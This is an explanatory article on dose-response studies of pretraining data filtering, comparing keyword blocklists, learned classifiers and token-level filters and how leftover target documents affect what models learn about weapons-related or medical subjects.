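# Dose-response studies of filter strictness and leftover documents in pretraining

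## What these experiments vary and what they measure

Pretraining data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from a language model's training material before training begins, so that the model never learns the subject. Filters miss some of this text, and the model may learn from what remains. Dose-response studies, a term borrowed from pharmacology, measure how much it learns. Researchers train separate models on versions of the training material that contain different amounts of the unwanted text (the dose), then test what each model knows (the response). The target domain is the subject developers want to keep out. The retained domain is everything the model should still learn, especially the subjects closest to the target, such as biology when the target is medicine.

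Preventing misuse is the main reason to want such a curve. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a few hundred steps are often enough to undo a safeguard that developers added at the end of training. Adding knowledge that the model never had is harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore removed biology text that could help someone build a biological weapon. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did the same for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also suggest removing papers on how AI systems could deceive or sabotage their developers, and others have proposed AI that knows little about human beings. Every such filter also removes some useful text, so a developer needs to know at what point making it stricter is no longer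 worthwhile.

### Corpus, tokens and loss

A pretraining corpus is the text a language model first learns from. Its documents are mostly web pages, along with scientific papers, code and reference works. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The main corpus of O'Brien and colleagues held 409,935,485 documents and about 500 billion tokens, or about 1,200 tokens per document. Newer corpora are larger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of about 6 trillion tokens for a family of open models.

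During pretraining, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Researchers use loss on target-domain text, such as medical papers, as a rough gauge of the model's knowledge of that domain, since worse predictions give a higher loss.

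### How a filter decides

A filter scores each document and removes those that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. The simplest score is a count of words from a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more of them. A learned classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, instead scores how strongly a document resembles the target domain.

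A threshold means little outside the classifier it was set for. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 for theirs, while Chen and colleagues report their main result at 0.939. Many studies therefore state strictness as the share of the corpus removed. Filtering can also act on units smaller than a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, scored individual tokens and either left the medical ones out of the loss or replaced them with a placeholder, keeping the rest of each document in use.

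Recall and precision describe a filter's errors. Recall is the share of target-domain text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed text that belonged to the target domain. A stricter threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had 98% recall on labelled test documents, with 58% precision on one test set and 44% on another.

Classifier builders often pick the threshold that maximises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 weights the two equally, which makes it a poor fit when leftover documents are the main worry. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that the F1-best threshold of its medical classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20% of all tokens. On test documents, this cut had 99% recall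 and 45% precision.

### Three quantities that go by the name of dose

The share of the corpus removed is easy to report because calculating it doesn't require knowing what the filter missed. The residual count is the number of target-domain documents (or tokens) left after filtering. The residual share is that count divided by the size of the filtered corpus. A filter can remove a large share of the corpus and still miss many target-domain documents.

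Simple bookkeeping connects them. Take a corpus of N documents, of which a share π (the prevalence) belongs to the target domain, and a filter with recall r and precision p. The corpus holds Nπ target documents and the filter catches Nπr of them. Only a fraction p of what it removes is on target, so the total removed is larger than the catch:

- Number removed = Nπr / p
- Residual count = Nπ(1 − r)
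- Residual share = Nπ(1 − r) / (N − Nπr / p)

The table works through an illustrative case of 410 million documents, with an assumed 1% (4.1 million) on target. The corpus size and the figures of 98% and 44% follow O'Brien and colleagues, and the 85% recall corresponds to the threshold with the best F1 score in Glarou and Jaggi. The other two precision values are included to show that precision has little effect on the residue.

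| Recall | Precision | Documents removed | Share of corpus removed | Residual count | Residual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 44% | 9.1 million | 2.2% | 82,000 | 0.020% |
| 98% | 12% | 33 million | 8.2% | 82,000 | 0.022% |
| 85% | 44% | 7.9 million | 1.9% | 615,000 | 0.153% |
| 85% | 72% | 4.8 million | 1.2% | 615,000 | 0.152% |

Lowering a filter's recall from 98% to 85% leaves 7.5 times as many target documents in the corpus, but at equal precision it only reduces the share of the corpus removed from 2.2% to 1.9%. Lowering precision from 44% to 12% nearly quadruples the amount removed without removing any more target documents.

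Prevalence, the share of documents that are on target, is usually the least certain term. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus. If its precision there was 44%, as on the test set, then about 3.8% of the corpus was on target and roughly 310,000 on-target documents stayed in. If only 1% was on target, precision was nearer 12% and about 82,000 stayed in. The test set can't be used to estimate prevalence in the corpus, because more than a third of its documents were on target, a far higher proportion than a web corpus is likely to contain.

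The residual share falls almost in proportion to the residual count when a subject is rare, but not when it is common. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of chess games, and replies to check (an attack on the king) were one of the skills to withhold. Games without a check made up 5.8% of their stream. A filter that discards games containing a check with recall r leaves replies to check at (1 − r) / (0.058 + 0.942(1 − r)) of their original density. At 98% recall that is still 26%, because most of the harmless material is also in games with a check and is discarded too. Reaching a tenth of the original density requires a recall of about 99.4%.

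Researchers usually give filtered and unfiltered models the same amount of training, so they must make up for the text the filter removes. Chen and colleagues built their filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, which added new leftovers along with the new documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one full pass through the data, so those models saw some leftovers twice. In both cases, the model sees somewhat more target text than the residual-count formula gives.

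The formula also works best for documents mainly about the target domain. The labels researchers use to estimate recall often miss short passages about the target in documents on other subjects.

### Responses

Most studies report one or more of these measures:

- Multiple-choice accuracy above chance: guessing among four options gives 25%, so researchers subtract that before comparing models. The filter of Chen and colleagues lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a third of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance.
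- Fill-in answers, or cloze tests: the model sees the question without the options. Researchers compute how probable it finds each candidate answer, correct for length, and count the question as right if the true answer comes out on top.
- Loss on target text: this is the average next-token loss on documents kept out of training, such as articles from the medical database PubMed. A variant, answer loss, covers only the words of the correct answer to a test question.
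- Compute slowdown: this is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model's loss on the target domain, a figure that researchers read off the unfiltered models' curve of loss against compute.
- Relearning cost: this is the amount of target-domain text that brings a filtered model up to the unfiltered one after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi count it in PubMed tokens, and Marosi and Antal as a percentage of the tokens that a model of the same size needs when it starts from nothing.

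For any of these measures, the floor is the level of target knowledge or behaviour that remains when the measured dose is zero. This level may differ from what random guessing would produce.

### Why a score near chance can mislead

Accuracy measures only how often a model ranks the correct option first. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 5% to 25% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, it has learned a good deal, but its accuracy does not change. Small models are in this position for much of their training. Ettinger and colleagues note that such models can perform at random chance on some tasks. Rathi and Radford found their smaller models too weak for benchmark questions to show whether filtering worked, and used multiple-choice tests only on their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

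Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora to find which measurement on a small model best predicts which corpus will perform best at 1 billion parameters. At small scales, continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer predicted the best corpus at least as well as accuracy did. Glarou and Jaggi chose answer loss for the same reason.

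Larger models can also have more knowledge than their answers show. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a model may give a wrong answer even though it assigns a higher probability to a correct one, and proposes scoring all plausible answers instead of relying on a single reply. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations picked the right option more often than the model did, across two model families and several benchmarks. Part of this advantage may come from training the classifiers on correct answers.

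Among models that lacked the relevant training signal, the chess experiments give the clearest case of two measures producing different results. One model was never trained to predict replies to check, although those replies stayed in the games it read. It put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Judged on legality, it had barely learned the skill. Yet the legal reply it rated most likely was the move the player chose in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% by chance.

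Low scores are also poor predictors of how quickly a model will catch up. Marosi and Antal compared 207 retraining runs that started from models near their floor, and tried to predict from the starting score which run in a pair would need more data. The score gave the right order in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. They got the order right in 85% of pairs by using a measure of the model's general progress, based on how well a same-size model with access to the data would do at that stage.

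A model can also beat chance without knowing the subject. On the weapons-related biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues discarded the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. On the remaining 868, their strictest filter reduced accuracy from 43% to 35%, which still suggests that some knowledge survived. On the fill-in version, the same filter reduced accuracy from 36% to 24%, about the level of guessing. The fill-in result is the better guide to factual recall because the model has no options to compare.

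Loss on target text can't get stuck at chance level, but it can mislead because a model can learn to predict the prose of medical papers without recovering the facts. Glarou and Jaggi retrained a filtered model of 521 million parameters on about 120,000 tokens of PubMed, after which it predicted PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered model. Its answer loss on medical questions, however, went from 1.37 above the unfiltered model's to 1.54 above. Matching the unfiltered model's loss on papers can therefore take far less retraining than relearning medicine.

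## Keyword blocklists compared with learned classifiers

Developers used word lists to clean web text long before anyone tried to keep a model from learning a particular science. The developers of C4, a web corpus from 2020, removed every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the discarded pages and traced the list to a search engine that used it to keep offensive words out of autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the rule could remove health advice along with pornography. Dodge and colleagues also tested whether the rule disproportionately removed text that mentions minority identities or uses non-white dialects of English, and O'Brien and colleagues cite their work as evidence of cultural bias in content moderation.

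Word lists are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model for phones, uses them to remove profanity. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) applies them to whole websites, blocking a site when too many of its pages contain listed expressions. The rule was designed to favour recall, so it also removed many harmless sites. Learned classifiers allow finer filtering. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, removes individual sentences from Reddit posts when a classifier scores them above 0.4 for toxicity or hate speech.

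A classifier finds only what resembles its training examples. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) rebuilt a common kind of quality filter by training a classifier to tell 50,000 high-quality documents from 50,000 random web pages. Most of the harmful sentences remained after filtering, although some developers expect such filters to remove toxic text as well. Among mentions of people, the filters mainly affected those of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier could not attribute this to the removal of harmful passages, because so much harmful text remained.

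### How the Deep Ignorance pipeline works

O'Brien and colleagues use both methods in sequence. A blocklist screens every document, and a learned classifier can then review the ones it flags. They built both from papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio, the weapons-related biology test, had already sorted: 24,453 on the target domain and 66,360 on general biology. The blocklist came together in four steps:

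1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, read the 15,231 target papers in the training split and extracted specialised terms from each. Its instructions were to skip everyday words and words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common.
2. The same model then judged each term on its own and kept those relevant to biological risk.
3. The team compared how often each term occurs in target papers and in general biology papers. They kept a term only if target papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences, a cut-off they chose by trying several values on separate validation papers.
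4. The 6,178 terms that remained became the blocklist. Any document with fewer than two of them enters the training corpus without further review.

About 91.6% of pretraining documents pass the blocklist. The stricter version of the pipeline uses only the blocklist and removes the other 8.42%. The two-stage version sends them to ModernBERT-Large, a small model trained to recognise the target domain. The model scores long documents in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105.

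The classifier runs only on documents the blocklist has flagged. It can return harmless documents to the corpus, but it can't remove harmful documents the blocklist missed, so the two-stage filter's recall can't exceed the blocklist's.

The blocklist ran first because looking up words needs only ordinary processors, while a classifier needs the same expensive chips as training. The two-stage pipeline added 0.83% to the compute of training one model, and half of that went on writing synthetic examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on flagged documents took about 0.25%. If flagged documents are of average length, running it on the entire corpus would have taken about 3%. These percentages would be smaller for larger models, because the compute needed to filter a corpus doesn't grow with the size of the model trained on it. The case for putting a blocklist first is therefore weaker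 than it may look, at least for a classifier this small.

### Why the blocklist removes so much harmless text

The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of its 6,178 terms. A target paper is likely to contain many of them, so high recall is easy to achieve. But the rule also flags documents that use two of the terms in passing, which is more likely in longer documents. Many of the terms, such as "bioinformatics", are also common in ordinary biology, because a term can meet the 40% cut-off even if general biology papers account for most of its uses. On the test set of papers and rewritten papers, precision was 58%, and the published counts imply that the blocklist flagged just over half of the off-target documents.

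Precision fell to 44% when O'Brien and colleagues added 7,664 web documents to the test. Llama 3.3 had labelled these documents, which all came from a sample of web text that the blocklist had already flagged. Every off-target document therefore counted as a false positive, and no on-target document could count as a miss. So the 98% recall applies only to scientific papers and rewrites of them. They did not measure recall on the web corpus because that would have required labelling a great many documents.

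The same labels help estimate prevalence. Llama, which was instructed to count borderline cases as on target, labeled only about 8,500 of some 75,000 flagged web documents (11%) as on target. If the sample is representative, the blocklist caught about 3.9 million target documents, roughly 1% of the corpus. That supports the lower of the two prevalence estimates (1% rather than 3.8%) and suggests that nearly nine in ten of the removed documents were off target. The number of target documents left in the corpus is much less certain, since it would be about 80,000 with 98% recall on web pages but nearly 440,000 with 90% recall.

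### Teaching a classifier to look past the format

Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. This is also a problem for a classifier, which can score well partly by learning what such papers look like. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned that it would then miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news article or a set of exam questions.

They addressed this with data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. A smaller Llama model rewrote each target paper as a lecture, an article and an exam, adding about 45,800 positive examples to the original 15,231. It also rewrote a sample of the general biology papers, because otherwise the classifier could have learned to treat machine-written style as a sign of the target domain. The team kept all versions of a paper in the same split, so that no test document was a version of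 a paper used in training. They also added off-target documents on subjects such as law, physics and cybersecurity, along with the Llama-labelled web pages.

Rewriting a paper changes its format but adds no subject matter, so the training examples still lack anything that appears in real lectures or forum posts but in none of the labelled papers. The web pages could fill some of that gap, but the team drew them only from documents with at least two blocklist terms. Glarou and Jaggi, who filtered medical text, also list missed subdomains as an unresolved problem and did not test how much their classifier's quality mattered.

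The classifier didn't correct all of the blocklist's mistakes either. For example, the two-stage filter still removed a news item about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. With a threshold as low as 0.0105, the classifier flags documents that only faintly resemble the target domain.

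### Four filters with nearly the same result

To compare the filters, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters in two phases. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and a second phase, called annealing, used 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, about 30% of it academic or encyclopaedic. Each phase used either the blocklist alone or the two-stage filter, giving four combinations. The paper has no score for a fifth filtered model, called "extra weak", but *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a web page EleutherAI published with the models, reports one. Guessing gives 25% on both target tests.

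| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Target average | General average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Extra weak | Extra weak | 38.02% | 29.37% | 33.70% | 55.83% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist only | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
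| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |

All four combinations reduced the target average by about 9 or 10 points, and only 1.07 points separate the best from the worst. That gap could easily be noise, since each average has a standard error of roughly one point with 868 multiple-choice and 1,076 fill-in questions. The unfiltered model's multiple-choice score also varies between tables in the paper, appearing as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55%. The order isn't stable either, since EleutherAI reports that before annealing, the model with the looser two-stage filter averaged 29.12%, slightly lower than the 29.47% for the model with the blocklist alone.

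The results are also similar because both versions start from the same blocklist, so target documents with fewer than two listed terms remain in all four corpora. The filters differ only on flagged documents that the classifier scored at 0.0105 or below, and those probably contain little of the target domain. In annealing, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%. The blocklist alone is much stricter by share removed, but the number of target documents left may hardly differ.

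All four fill-in scores are within two points of guessing, so they cannot differ by much. The choice of annealing filter also probably mattered less than it might seem, because the unfiltered model had learned nearly all of its fill-in knowledge before annealing began. Its fill-in score was 36.06% before annealing and 36.34% after. Its multiple-choice score rose by almost five points during annealing, perhaps because the annealing data included a lot of question-and-answer text.

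None of these models was trained on data filtered by the classifier alone. The grid therefore shows that adding a classifier after the blocklist can restore a good deal of harmless text with little or no increase in target knowledge, but not whether a classifier run on the whole corpus would find documents that the blocklist missed. O'Brien and colleagues tried only one trained classifier in these runs, whereas Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six.

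On the general tests, the two-stage filter's advantage is smaller than the averages suggest. Most of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test fell from 63% to 47% during annealing, so LAMBADA results can swing widely even without filtering. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, using the blocklist alone throughout training lowered the score by 1.7 points. Switching to the two-stage filter for annealing reduced the drop to 0.1 points.

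Because losing so much harmless text did so little damage, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, concluded that filtering text about AI was not worth the complexity or the risk of losing useful text, because it added only a small benefit on top of extra documents that showed AI behaving well. The two conclusions are compatible, since the first concerns knowledge and the second concerns behaviour, which developers can also shape by adding text.

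### How the shortcut correction changes the measured effect

The multiple-choice scores in the table leave out the 405 questions that three language models had answered correctly from the options alone. Without this correction, the blocklist looks considerably more effective:

| Questions | Unfiltered | Blocklist only | Drop | Share of lead over guessing lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 12.9 points | 46% |
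| The 405 with shortcuts | 73.33% | 49.14% | 24.2 points | 50% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.20% | 34.68% | 8.5 points | 47% |

The blocklist lowered accuracy almost three times as much on questions that a model can answer by elimination as on other questions, even though elimination seems to require no knowledge of the subject. A model probably needs some familiarity with the field to tell which option sounds right, and filtering removes that too. The correction may therefore have removed some real knowledge as well as guesswork.

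Dropping the shortcut questions cuts the measured effect by a third in percentage points but barely changes it as a share of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. That share is therefore the better measure for comparing filters across different tests.

The correction also changes which filter comes out ahead. On all 1,273 questions, the model with the blocklist in both phases showed less knowledge than the one with two-stage annealing, scoring 39.91% against 41.16%. On the 868 better questions that remain, it showed more, scoring 34.68% against 33.87%. A developer who relied on the full test might have concluded that the stricter annealing filter was worth its extra losses.

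The team dropped 197 questions from the fill-in test that make no sense without their options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. The blocklist eliminated the whole lead on that test.

Unfamiliarity with exam-style questions can't explain the lower multiple-choice scores. The filter might have removed exam-style text, so O'Brien and colleagues trained both the unfiltered model and the one with two-stage annealing on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after running the blocklist over them. Each model gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten.

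### What a looser threshold leaves behind

The extra weak filter uses the same blocklist and classifier as the two-stage filter but raises the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5. At that threshold, the classifier removes only documents it rates as more likely than not to be on target. Misses are worse than false alarms here, whereas 0.5 is a natural default when the two are equally bad. The filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

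The extra weak filter lowered the target average by 6.0 points, compared with 9.8 for the blocklist alone, although it removed only about a ninth as many pretraining documents. Much of what a model can learn seems to come from the documents that a classifier is surest about.

The model with the extra weak filter scored 33.70%, 3.2 points above the 30.50% for the model with the two-stage filter in both phases. This gap is larger than any among the four combinations, and it appears on both tests. On the fill-in questions, the model with the extra weak filter scored more than four points above guessing, while the other scored less than one point above. The model evidently learned something from documents that scored between 0.0105 and 0.5, even though the classifier rated most of them harmless.

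The share of documents removed does not show whether a filter has removed enough. Llama's labels imply that about 1% of the pretraining corpus was target material, and the extra weak filter removed 0.94%, almost exactly the estimated amount. Either it removed some of the wrong documents, or ordinary biology text also helps a model answer the questions, or both. In any of these cases, setting a threshold so that the share removed matches the estimated prevalence would leave too much behind.

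A high classifier score doesn't guarantee that a model will learn much from a document, either. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the highest-scoring documents from the annealing data. The same number of tokens from the labelled papers raised target scores further, especially on the fill-in test. Part of that advantage arises because the test's makers wrote questions from some of those papers. Still, two corpora with the same residual count can contain quite different doses, depending on which documents the filter missed.

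## Threshold sweeps over documents and tokens

In a threshold sweep, researchers keep one classifier, move its threshold in steps and train a new model at each step. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference between two of the models comes from the text that scored between their thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues used only two thresholds, 0.0105 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues swept more thresholds for weapons-related text, and Rathi and Radford did the same for medical text.

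### Anthropic's six ways of scoring a document

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring text for weapons-related information. They built five kinds of scorer, some in two versions:

- Fine-tuned classifier: a small language model, much smaller than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, that the team trained on labelled harmful and harmless text.
- Prompted classifier: the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received a written set of rules about harmful content and flagged text that broke them.
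- Holdout loss: a comparison of two models, one of them specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model predicts a document much better than the ordinary one does, the document is probably harmful.
- FastText: a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words, which costs orders of magnitude less to run than the small language model.
- String matching: a count of names from a list of sensitive terms, relative to the document's length. This was the cheapest method.

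The team had no labelled documents to test the filters on, so they had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of the same model without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a weapons-related test. The prompted classifier scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The team left string matching out of the ranking because its list covers only some kinds of harm.

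Sonnet was too expensive to run on an entire pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier. They tried the classifier alone, with the prompted classifier as a second step, and with string matching in parallel. They then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one model in each pair on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

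### A third of a small lead

At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues express this as a relative score, the share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing that remains after filtering. The lead shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which gives a score of 0.67, or a loss of 33%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model 7.7%. Because the unfiltered model knew so few answers, the experiment can't show how the same filter would affect a model that scores 60% or 70%.

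Each accuracy has an error of ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the 33% figure has a standard error of five to six points. The drop is real, but comparing a single pair of models could distinguish two thresholds only if they differed a lot.

For ordinary prose and code, the team used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average next-token loss. Their score is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a rise from 10.0 to 10.2 gives 0.98. A score of 1 means no change on either scale, but other scores are hard to compare across the two, because losing 2% of a lead over guessing may not represent the same loss of ability as a 2% rise in perplexity.

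Among the harmless subjects, chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive, so Chen and colleagues used them to compare the three filters. With the filter they chose, they saw no clear harm on four of the five harmless tests. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. At a threshold of 0.939, scores didn't drop significantly on any of the harmless tests.

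Chen and colleagues plot results for several thresholds but give exact accuracies only for 0.939, and they don't state what share of the corpus that threshold removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the same problem among released models, whose documentation often omits how much data the developer filtered.

### The best classifier on paper made the worst filter

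Adding string matching to the fine-tuned classifier brought no consistent improvement, probably because the classifier already caught most documents containing the listed names. Adding the prompted classifier was worse. Although it had ranked first on the synthetic documents, the two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. The rise could be noise, since the errors above imply an uncertainty of about six points in the relative score. The lack of a drop is harder to attribute to noise, because the fine-tuned classifier alone had produced one.

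Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A model's answer to an exam question is short, clean and about one thing, whereas a web page may have only two relevant paragraphs in a long discussion. The test may also have overstated the performance of the prompted classifier in particular, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the documents and judged them. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a model learns the boundary better from labelled examples.

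The order of the two steps may matter as well. Since Sonnet couldn't process the whole corpus, it presumably reviewed only the documents the small model had flagged. As in O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage pipeline, the second classifier could then only return documents to the corpus, so every target document it wrongly cleared would remain in the training data. A narrow definition of "harmful" would also clear textbook-like material that contains no instructions for making a weapon but still helps a model answer the questions.

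A good F1 score was therefore not enough to predict whether a filter would work. The team had also read samples of the flagged documents and found them correctly flagged, but this measures precision and can't show what the filter missed. The team found the problem only by training models on the filtered data. A developer who can't train a model for every candidate filter could at least test the filters on documents from the corpus itself, then train small models on data filtered by the best few.

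### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough to train many times learn some medicine but almost nothing about weapons. Biology was the closest domain they wanted the models to retain. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, after finding that even their largest models learned too little medicine from ordinary web text to score well on medical tests. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but excludes psychiatry, public health and non-medical genetics.

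Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in two ways. Suppose "insert the catheter" is marked as medical in the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch". Loss masking keeps the whole sentence in the model's input, but training ignores the model's predictions for the marked words. "Catheter" is still in the context when the model predicts "before lunch", so the model can learn something about how the word relates to its surroundings. Removal replaces each marked token with a placeholder, and training ignores the predictions there too. This keeps the word out of the model's input but leaves the sentence incomplete.

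Token filtering needs a label for every token, which nobody could write by hand. Rathi and Radford obtained labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of content. They used an existing one with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical. After the team discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.
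2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
3. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that produced any positive response on at least one medical feature, and kept spreading until nothing changed.

Requiring two features guards against bad descriptions and against broad features that also respond to biochemistry. The third step captures whole phrases, since "insert" isn't a medical word on its own.

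Running a model with 9 billion parameters over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team labelled a sample and trained a classifier that needs less compute on 8.2 million of its tokens, half of them medical. The classifier uses the internal activity of two small language models, one that processes text from left to right and one from right to left. It needs both directions because the words that show whether "virus" means a disease or a computer program may come before or after it.

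On FineWeb-Edu documents, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used for documents. Rathi and Radford's own document classifier scored 0.941, but it had the easier task of matching one label per document, so its higher score doesn't make it better than the token classifier.

They also set each token classifier to remove exactly 20% of tokens and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. The more accurate classifiers generally gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping everything else. Classifiers' test scores therefore helped predict how well they worked as filters, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that the test documents came from the same corpus the team filtered.

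The method can work without sparse autoencoders, which may lack suitable features for a more obscure subject. When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and each token took the label of the text it came from, the resulting token filters were only slightly less effective.

### The sweep from 3% to 50% of tokens

For the main sweep, Rathi and Radford set thresholds so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained models of 521 million parameters at each setting, once with the document classifier and once with the token classifier. They measured loss on medical articles from PubMed and on biology papers from the preprint site bioRxiv. The token-filtered models had a lower biology loss than the document-filtered models at any medical loss.

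This is because many documents mix medical and non-medical text. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical by the autoencoder's labels. If those documents are of average length, removing them also deletes non-medical text amounting to 9% of the corpus, much of it probably biology. About 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, 37% were more than a tenth medical, and the other 40% or so had a few medical tokens in otherwise unrelated text. A document filter has to either leave those few tokens in or remove a lot of harmless text with them.

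Some of the stray medical tokens are probably mislabelled, since even a low error rate would produce a few in any long document. The share of documents with no medical content may therefore be well above 23%.

The evaluation also favors token filtering. Rathi and Radford removed irrelevant tokens from the test texts with the same autoencoder labels they used to train the token classifier, so medical loss is measured on the kind of token the filter is trained to detect. They acknowledge that measuring loss favors loss masking in particular, because masking directly affects how the model learns to predict those tokens.

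For that reason they also gave their largest models medical exams and open questions. The models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of these exams and on the medical part of MMLU, but about as well on retained subjects. They answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering reduced correct answers less. Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy in biology. These tests used only the threshold with the best F1 score for each method, so they support the ranking of the methods but add no data points to the sweep.

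Glarou and Jaggi later trained both kinds of filter on the same corpus. The document filter removed 20% of tokens, while the token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table gives the rise in answer loss on medical and biology questions compared with an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Ratio | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology | Ratio |
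| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.8 | 2.39 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 2.47 | 0.61 | 4.0 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 2.9 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 3.0 |

Token filtering damaged medical knowledge about twice as much as document filtering did, while removing no more text. It also damaged biology knowledge about twice as much, so the ratio between the two hardly changed. In these runs, the token filter acted like a stricter filter and was hardly more selective.

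This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal medical loss. Glarou and Jaggi trained with only one document threshold, and it already caught 99% of medical documents. A stricter threshold would mostly remove harmless text, so document filtering might never reach the token filter's medical loss without harming biology performance more. Testing that would require document filters that remove 30% or 40% of tokens.

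### Where returns diminish

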